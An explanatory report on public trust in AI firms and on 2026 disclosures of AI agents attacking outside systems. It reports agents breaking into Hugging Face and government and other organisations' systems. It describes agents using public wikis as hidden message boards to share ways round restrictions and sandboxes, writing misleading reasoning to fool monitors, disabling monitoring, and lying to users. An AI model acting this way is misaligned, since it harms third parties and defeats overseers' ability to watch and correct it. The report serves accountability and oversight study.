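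Bryson Gillette also quizzed people on what AI can already do. The 15 per cent with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The top 24 per cent preferred university researchers, and about a quarter of them trusted no one. Part of this pattern may come from the quiz, which gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, both of which are reasons to be wary of the companies.

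The preference for academics also appears outside the United States. Sanchis (2026) surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries in the first half of 2026 for *Perceptions of AI*, a study for the communications consultancy CARMA. Academics were the most trusted sources of information on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted, although executives made up almost half of the commentators in the media coverage CARMA analysed. Each country had only 300 to 400 respondents, so results for any one country have a margin of error of five or six points.

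Americans held similar views before most of them had used a chatbot. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 Americans about whom they trusted to develop AI in the public's interest. They trusted university researchers and the US military most and Facebook least, but the average respondent did not have even "a fair amount of confidence" in any of them.

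These surveys don't show whether the public believes a company's scientists more than its chief executive. Bryson Gillette combined "executives and engineers" in one answer. Polls comparing trust in whistleblowers with trust in either group are hard to find. University researchers, whom the public trusts most, usually study released models from outside, so they cannot confirm what companies say about their internal systems.

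Governments could in principle demand the evidence, but Americans have little faith in theirs. In the Veleonis poll, 58 per cent favoured more federal regulation of AI, but 83 per cent distrusted Congress to do it responsibly. In June 2026 CBS News found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. This may be why industry sometimes does better than politicians in polls, even though voters also distrust technology executives. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, and 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In July 2023, 82 per cent of 1,001 voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

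In a 2023 national survey of Americans, people who trusted the government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). A company that persuades people to trust it may therefore weaken the demand for laws that would let others check its claims.

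### Motives and competence

People may distrust an AI company because they think it will put profit before safety, or because they doubt it can control its models however hard it tries. Penalties for lying would reassure those who suspect its motives but not those who doubt its competence.

Pollsters rarely ask separately about doubts over AI companies' motives and doubts over their competence. A person who tells Ipsos that companies have not done enough to prevent harm may be thinking of greed or of incompetence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, comes closer to separating the two. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is a doubt about control, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. Respondents also tended to think that companies would not manage AI responsibly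 by themselves, which could reflect either doubt.

The clearest numbers measure public trust in AI systems rather than in their makers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Forty-nine per cent agreed that it could produce reliable content, and 26 per cent disagreed. Only 29 per cent agreed that its designers meant it to serve the public's best interest, and 42 per cent disagreed. Only 22 per cent thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision.

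In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 76 per cent of Americans said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) tested statements about AI companies' abilities and intentions, from having impressive technology to being "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". Respondents associated the companies most positively with access to information and scientific research, which concern usefulness. The surveys suggest that people credit the industry with ability more readily than with good intentions. They do not show how many people think a well-meaning company could keep a powerful model under control.

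### Opinion outside the United States

In a YouGov survey from autumn 2026, 59 per cent of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The figure was 52 per cent for arms manufacturers and 64 per cent for social media companies. Views varied more with how often people used AI than with party or gender. Among daily users, 41 per cent had a favourable view and 34 per cent an unfavourable one, while 76 per cent of those who had never used AI had an unfavourable view. Using AI may make people like the companies more, but people who already like them are also more likely to use it.

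Trust in governments varies more widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, drawing on surveys in more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A KPMG study, which Axios summarised in 2023, found confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI at 86 per cent in China, 70 in India and 60 in Singapore, compared with 49 in the United States and 45 in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their government to a pollster. Still, a regulator's statement that it has checked a company's claim would probably reassure more people in Singapore than in Britain.

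### What moved opinion in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, someone resigned publicly from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about the slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

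A rise of that size may be due to chance. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. Even if the rise is real, the incidents, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown came too close together to tell whether the companies' disclosures caused it.

Pollsters who repeated a question during the year found the following changes.

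| Question | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | The Straits Times |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) | Annenberg |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) | Annenberg |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 65% (March) | 72% (September) | Claims Journal |

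The Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed the same 1,241 people in both rounds, making real changes easier to detect. It found no significant change in how people expected AI to affect the country, but a clear rise in opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to catch most of the reaction to the summer's events. But the survey shows that opinion about AI could move quickly in 2026, and that it moved on an issue people could see in their own area and on their electricity bills.

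Much of the wider unease also came before the attack on Hugging Face. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 53 per cent in September 2026. Quinnipiac describes the September figure as little changed from March, so nearly all of the increase came before the attack. Gallup (2026) reports a steeper rise among adults under 30, from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 in 2025 and 47 in 2026.

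Opinion on the pace of development shows no obvious jump either. In February, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share was 71 per cent in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 per cent in the October AP-NORC poll. These polls used different methods. Pew, for instance, recorded 16 per cent as unsure, and excluding them would raise its figure to 75 per cent.

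The disclosures may still have had effects that these totals don't show. News of a break-in could have frightened some people while the company's candour reassured others, and these effects would partly cancel out. Separating them would require an experiment in which some people read an admission and others do not.

### Do the industry's own warnings cause the distrust?

Amodei, who often warns about the dangers of AI, denies that such warnings are the main cause of public hostility. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog in August (Willison, 2026), Amodei calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He says people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest case. He doubts that cheerful marketing would help and says the industry has yet to deliver on its promises, such as curing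 cancer.

Blaze Media's March 2026 column *AI's PR is in the toilet* takes the opposing view, arguing that the public naturally grows uneasy when the builders of a technology speculate about catastrophe. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and similar estimates from Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The column partly agrees with Amodei, however, because it also blames science fiction, fear for jobs, floods of low-quality AI content and distrust of large companies on both left and right.

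Both sides have an interest in whether warnings harm the industry's standing. If they don't, Amodei can keep issuing them with little downside, while those who want faster development would like them to stop.

The history of other technologies supports Amodei's account. According to an article in IPS Journal, most people cannot assess scientific evidence and judge a technology by the institutions behind it. By 2020 only 27 per cent of Americans thought genetically modified foods were safe, although about 88 per cent of scientists in one survey did. People in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are also more enthusiastic about AI than Americans and more likely to trust their governments, according to the article. A correlation across countries does not prove that one attitude causes the other, but it is what we would expect if Amodei's account is right.

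Yet general distrust of big companies cannot be the whole explanation. In the Veleonis survey, voters viewed four large technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft) positively by an average of 20 points, but viewed four others (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) negatively by 20 to 42 points. Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. Something about AI itself, or about the companies most closely tied to it, adds to the distrust.

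Warnings that machines might escape human control probably don't explain most of the public's distrust. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent feared that AI would eliminate jobs and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Sanchis notes that the media often linked executives' announcements about adopting AI with layoffs. Executives may therefore damage their standing more by promising efficiency than by talking about extinction.

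## What happened when AI companies reported their own failures in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government laboratory each admitted that AI agents in testing or training had attacked or misused other people's computers. None of these admissions is known to have been invented, but later accounts changed the number of events, the date when a company first saw signs of trouble, and the explanation of why the models behaved as they did.

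The table measures each delay from the day of the event, because the people affected were exposed from then on, whether or not the company had noticed.

| Episode | Who detected it | Delay before those affected and the public heard | First account | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately | Hugging Face found the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Models fixated on passing a test; OpenAI's security team found the activity | Agents had been cooperating since May, and staff had seen signs |
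| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's news | Up to nearly four months | Three incidents, mostly an operational failure | Four incidents, and misaligned models |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | Anthropic, while gathering files for an outside reviewer | More than seven months | Absent from the July count | Added in September |
| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute target real people, 25–28 July | The institute's security team | GitHub heard before publication; the public by mid-September | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Institute stated its doubts from the start |
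| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, May–July | A moderator saw spam; outside researchers identified agents | 103 days to public report | None until the researchers published | OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
| OpenAI's agents use further websites, May–July | Six sets of outside investigators | Two to four months | No number from OpenAI | Outside counts of 10 to 23 sites |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August | 84 days to the agency, 98 to the public | No evidence of access to patient records | Three more agencies possibly affected |
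| Wider review of agents' behaviour | OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Unknown | A handful of published cases | Press report of tens of thousands of episodes |

### Two companies investigating one attack

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test of hacking ability.

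That main claim has stood. But OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which flattered the company. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, its alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two. OpenAI might well have traced the break-in this way without Hugging Face's announcement, but a week late, and only because the agents had attacked OpenAI too.

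The August report also dated the start of the events two months earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and resumed hacking tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

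OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July alarm did not know about the message board, although the company's own responders had found one eight days earlier. A company's statement about when "we" learned of a problem can therefore be true of its executives but not its staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

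OpenAI's explanation of the models' behaviour also changed. In July it wrote that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and did not mention that they had been communicating. Later, on 28 July, it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. In August it described agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group.

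Early accounts of a break-in are often incomplete because nobody has finished reading the logs, so some revision is normal. Hugging Face, the victim, also corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the datasets involved and the role of third parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It had no motive to make OpenAI look better or worse by getting these details wrong.

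Outsiders got a partial look. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment. METR and Redwood Research state that they concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. They could therefore assess why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not the more embarrassing question of whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in May or June.

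The US senator Richard Blumenthal raised this in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review, and asks whether the company had refused the reviewers anything. He also quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If the employee is right, readers could easily have mistaken the event in the July statement for the first of its kind, when it was only the first that a victim had noticed.

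### Anthropic's three incidents become four

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day. It tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July, a fast response by the standards of 2026. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

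Much of it was also wrong or incomplete. Anthropic had promised METR access to its transcripts, and in August, while assembling them, staff found a set of runs that the July search had missed. One of them contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blamed its reliance on an "agentic search", in which AI agents looked for the relevant transcripts. The company found this fourth case only because it was preparing for an outside check, and before METR had read anything.

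Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic's July explanation held up less well than its July count. The company had written that its models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. In September it withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models tended to ignore evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a task. It admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

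For the most serious case, Anthropic reran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript, with the evidence altered. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

A second reassurance also weakened. In July Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" partly from its newest model having stopped once it realised that its target was real. When researchers replayed that run from various points, the model kept attacking in most replays, so Anthropic now says the stop may have been luck. In September Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one organisation. In July it had mentioned only that the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.

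These corrections are unusually frank, and outsiders had no obvious way to force them. But they did not reach everyone who had heard the first version. In July, BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, a National Public Radio report carried by the local station, put Anthropic's case under the heading "Human error led to Anthropic hacks". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, which covered events of late September, still gave the number as three and repeated the operational-failure explanation, weeks after Anthropic had abandoned both.

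### A government laboratory's count

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond what the tests allowed. The worst was an attempt to use fake identities to slip malicious code into a public software project.

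The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, and AISI traces most of them to one agent's sustained effort. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, so nine of its 43 runs must have been affected. Two organisations testing separately therefore found problems with the same model, which supports Anthropic's later view that Mythos 5 was worse than its other models.

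AISI was more careful than Anthropic in its claims about what the models believed. It wrote that its evidence was mixed and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. This caution makes its account less likely to need correction. AISI could also be more candid than the companies because it does not sell the models, although it had to admit that its own monitoring had been inadequate.

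### Messages on other people's websites

Researchers, rather than OpenAI, disclosed the next episode. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective, whose members include Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, reported that agents had spent weeks using DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents posted there about 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names, swapping answers to timed research tasks and tips for getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

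The researchers, who had no inside information, went looking for traces of other agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to list kinds of software that would let a visitor leave messages even if the visitor was only supposed to read. The list included old wikis. They then rebuilt the deleted pages from DSEwiki's public edit history.

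The researchers had to infer that the agents were OpenAI's. Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have typed. But about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and people on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began visiting the wiki on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a brief burst in early July. The researchers called their attribution an educated guess, and OpenAI confirmed it only later, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

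Reuters, which had the report in advance, cited two sources of its own who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and said it could not respond to a report it had not seen.

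That denial covers only the part of the allegation about the lawyers, and leaves open whether other staff resisted a wider inquiry and when officials first knew. The visits on 21 June show that somebody at OpenAI had looked at the wiki 75 days before the public heard of it, but not what that person understood or whom they told. In its 5 September statement, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" and the lack of disclosure. It did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

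Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. This is a fair argument against a well-planned cover-up, but a weaker one against simple reluctance to disclose, since the posts had gone unexplained for more than two months after the moderator began deleting them.

After the researchers published, others knew what to search for. On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman reported that six groups of investigators had found the agents' traces on more than ten other websites, including a chemistry teacher's wiki and link-shortening services run by two universities. The investigators matched text and usernames to those on the German wiki, or looked for activity on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

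Their totals differed. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, counted at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx said of the true extent, "We have no idea how much is out there". The figure for the German case also changed as people repeated it, from Reuters' "more than 15,000 edits" to "nearly 20,000" posts in Blumenthal's letter. Only OpenAI could settle either total, and it did not directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites.

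Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki and five of the other affected wikis, at first told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. A few hours after Reuters showed its findings to the company, he received an unsigned email. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, said OpenAI had contacted it shortly after the article appeared. Reuters described the agents' behaviour as closer to spam than hacking, and the harm was small, but the DSEwiki operator had spent hours cleaning up without knowing where the posts came from.

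### Eighty-four days

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during its review of misaligned behaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address that outside researchers normally use to report security flaws.

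OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 of the 84 days, so only the remaining 30 can count as a failure of candour. The earlier delay was a failure of detection, which the Australian government shared. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

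Services Australia took another five days to tell the country's cyber intelligence agency, and the public found out roughly two weeks after OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, describes delays and worries in Canberra too.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, but its inquiries were continuing. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected.

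On 9 September, OpenAI told Reuters that it had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". By then it had known about the Medicare portal incident for four weeks, and it notified Services Australia the next day. The statement may well be true, since the agent took far less from the portal than the swarm took from Hugging Face. But few readers would have guessed from it that OpenAI already knew of an unauthorised entry into a government health system.

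### The companies' reasons for waiting

Fortune reported that in the first days OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was "still really doing full investigation". Rushing an explanation can lead to mistakes. Anthropic blamed its wish to publish quickly for both the transcripts it missed and the explanation it had to withdraw. A company that is still investigating therefore has good reason to wait before explaining an event, but it should still tell the victim that the event happened. Services Australia could have started checking its own logs on 11 August if OpenAI had sent it a one-sentence notice.

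OpenAI gave a different reason in the wiki case. On 5 September it wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach with a victim, so it went through the usual security incident response. The wiki looked like another example of behaviour OpenAI had already described in general terms.

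The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that this distinction is real, and that existing European reporting rules do not clearly cover a wiki full of agents' messages either. It also quotes Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research group Transluce, who wants AI held to the standards of other high-risk scientific research. Another Next Web article argues that OpenAI published categories of risk while withholding specific instances of them. The difference matters to people who rely on these disclosures. If a system card reports only that models sometimes evade oversight, the owner of a wiki in Austria or Germany cannot learn from it that they have done so on his site.

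The third reason was that reviews were still running. OpenAI told the trade publication ITPro that it was ranking cases by severity and effect on third parties, and would reach spam-like activity later (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Ranking is sensible with so many records to read, but the company did it alone, and outsiders could not see the order or object to it. The ranking also did not prevent a 30-day wait in the Medicare case.

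The sequence of events is the strongest evidence against all three explanations. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them. If reviews and classification alone had determined the timing, the company's announcements would not have followed other people's reports so often. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six more cases, the earliest from October 2025, but warned that the list was not comprehensive.

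### What outsiders could establish on their own

Evidence from outside the companies makes it very unlikely in most cases that the incidents were stunts to show off the power of the companies' new tools, a possibility that some commentators had wondered about, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI said anything. A software project's human maintainer rejected the malicious code that AISI's test agent had submitted. OpenAI also stayed silent about the wiki, which would be odd if it had wanted publicity.

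Outsiders could learn a good deal about what the agents did on public systems. They could read the posts on DSEwiki and date them to the minute. But they could not tell which model had written the posts, what task it had been given, how many other runs had behaved the same way, or how OpenAI had responded. They could only infer the link to OpenAI until the company confirmed it.

Outsiders had almost no evidence with which to check Anthropic's account of its incidents. The company did not name the affected organisations, and those it reached had noticed nothing. A malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, stayed up for about an hour before automatic checks removed it. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Irregular, the testing firm in whose environments the first three incidents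 happened, publicly thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency". This provides some corroboration, but Irregular is a business partner that shared responsibility for the mistake.

Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now check its interpretation of that case. For the other cases, outsiders depend on METR, which has an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to receive confidential information from staff. These terms are much broader than those of the OpenAI review.

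### "We found three"

In July, Anthropic said that it had "identified three incidents" in the runs it had reviewed, which left open the possibility that there were more. Much of the coverage, and probably most readers, took this to mean that there had been only three.

Even a good search can leave a large gap between the number of incidents found and the number that occurred. Suppose a search catches each incident three times out of four, which was Anthropic's rate in July if four is the true total. If exactly three incidents occurred, the search would find all three 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). If four occurred, it would find exactly three 42 per cent of the time as well (4 × 0.75³ × 0.25). If five occurred, it would find exactly three 26 per cent of the time. A report of three incidents is therefore no reason to favour a true total of three over four, and five remains quite possible.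 The calculation assumes that the search misses incidents independently. Anthropic's miss was worse because it left out a whole set of transcripts, which might have contained any number of incidents.

The September scan is better evidence because it covered far more records and found all four known cases again. But four cases is a small test. A scan that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and the people who designed the September scan already knew what the four cases looked like.

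A model used to read the transcripts may also be misled by them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too. The scan did catch that incident, but it might have missed others in which the model was more convincing.

Any count also depends on what the company decides to include. Anthropic's "no other cases of similar or worse severity" and OpenAI's "not matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face" both leave room for an unknown number of milder cases. In late September, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, including escapes from test environments and hijacked websites, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware. Most had caused no real harm, and many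 were failed attempts or came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Axios' sources said the total was this large because laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests, so a small percentage adds up.

Axios's figures are consistent with Anthropic's only if the two use "incident" to mean very different things. Tens of thousands of episodes in hundreds of thousands of tests would be a rate of at least 1 or 2%. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Both figures could be accurate if Axios counted every attempt to break a rule and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organisations. A regulator who heard only Axios's figure would think the problem far more common than one who heard only Anthropic's.

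A company that wanted people to believe its count could publish the definition it used, the records it searched, the records it left out, and how often its search misses cases. It could estimate that miss rate by hiding transcripts of known misbehaviour among the rest and reporting how many the search found. If the search found 95 of 100 hidden cases of varied kinds, a reported count of three would probably be close to the true number.

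## When are employees' warnings believed?

Employees are the most likely people to contradict a company's account of its own failures, but outsiders can rarely inspect their evidence either. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at the two companies no longer thought it safe to release their strongest internal models. The article relied almost entirely on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies.

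### Two dozen unnamed sources

Outsiders can check one of the sources' claims fairly well: that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the ones on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a published proof without trusting the company behind it.

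The more alarming claim is that these models are "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Outsiders have not seen those tests, and the phrase could describe a model that breaks out of every test environment or one that ignores an instruction in one run in a thousand. The summer's break-ins also involved unreleased models, which makes the claim plausible, but those were earlier models.

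Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the sources described models that wrote misleading chains of thought to satisfy human monitors. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI had already disclosed two similar cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

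It is hard to know how many employees "many" refers to. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter in July urging the US government to slow the pace of AI. One signatory, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. If Wang was right, "many" is a fair word for more than a thousand people across the industry, as long as readers don't take it to mean most employees. The letter was also about the speed of development, so signing it did not mean that someone thought a particular model was unsafe to release.

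In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which disputes one proposed remedy, and that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios gave no response from executives to the employees' fear that the executives would put profit before safety. A company must know whether it can control its newest model in tests, so the lack of a denial counts in the sources' favour, but only slightly, because spokespeople often avoid arguing with anonymous sources.

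Both companies had also begun to hold back. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which members of Congress noted that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These pauses come close to what Mills's sources wanted, but filters against misuse stop customers from doing harm, whereas the sources feared models that nobody could control.

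### How earlier warnings turned out

| Warning | Who spoke, and at what cost | What they claimed | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, June 2022 | Named Google engineer; lost his job | LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, was sentient | Nothing that supports the claim |
| Letter to OpenAI's board, reported November 2023 | Unnamed researchers; no known cost | A discovery called Q* could threaten humanity | The method worked; the letter never surfaced; the threat remains unproven |
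| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Seven named and six anonymous, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind; one had risked most of his wealth | Companies withhold information about risks and silence staff | Contracts proved the silencing |
| Emails to OpenAI executives, months before July 2026 | Two unnamed employees; no known cost | OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests | The break-in at Hugging Face |
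| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Named Anthropic researcher; resigned | AI's builders think it could kill everyone this decade | Senior colleagues agreed; the danger itself remains a forecast |
| Axios sources, November 2026 | Unnamed; risked dismissal | The newest models may be impossible to control | Power confirmed, lack of control not |

Lemoine gave his name and published a long conversation with LaMDA as evidence that it was sentient. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and then dismissed him, saying that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found no support for them. Almost no specialist believed him. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing will describe feelings when asked about them, whether or not it has any, so his transcript was about equally likely in either case. Losing his job over the claim showed that he was sincere but could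 not show that he was right, because working on the model gave him no way to detect sentience that other people lacked.

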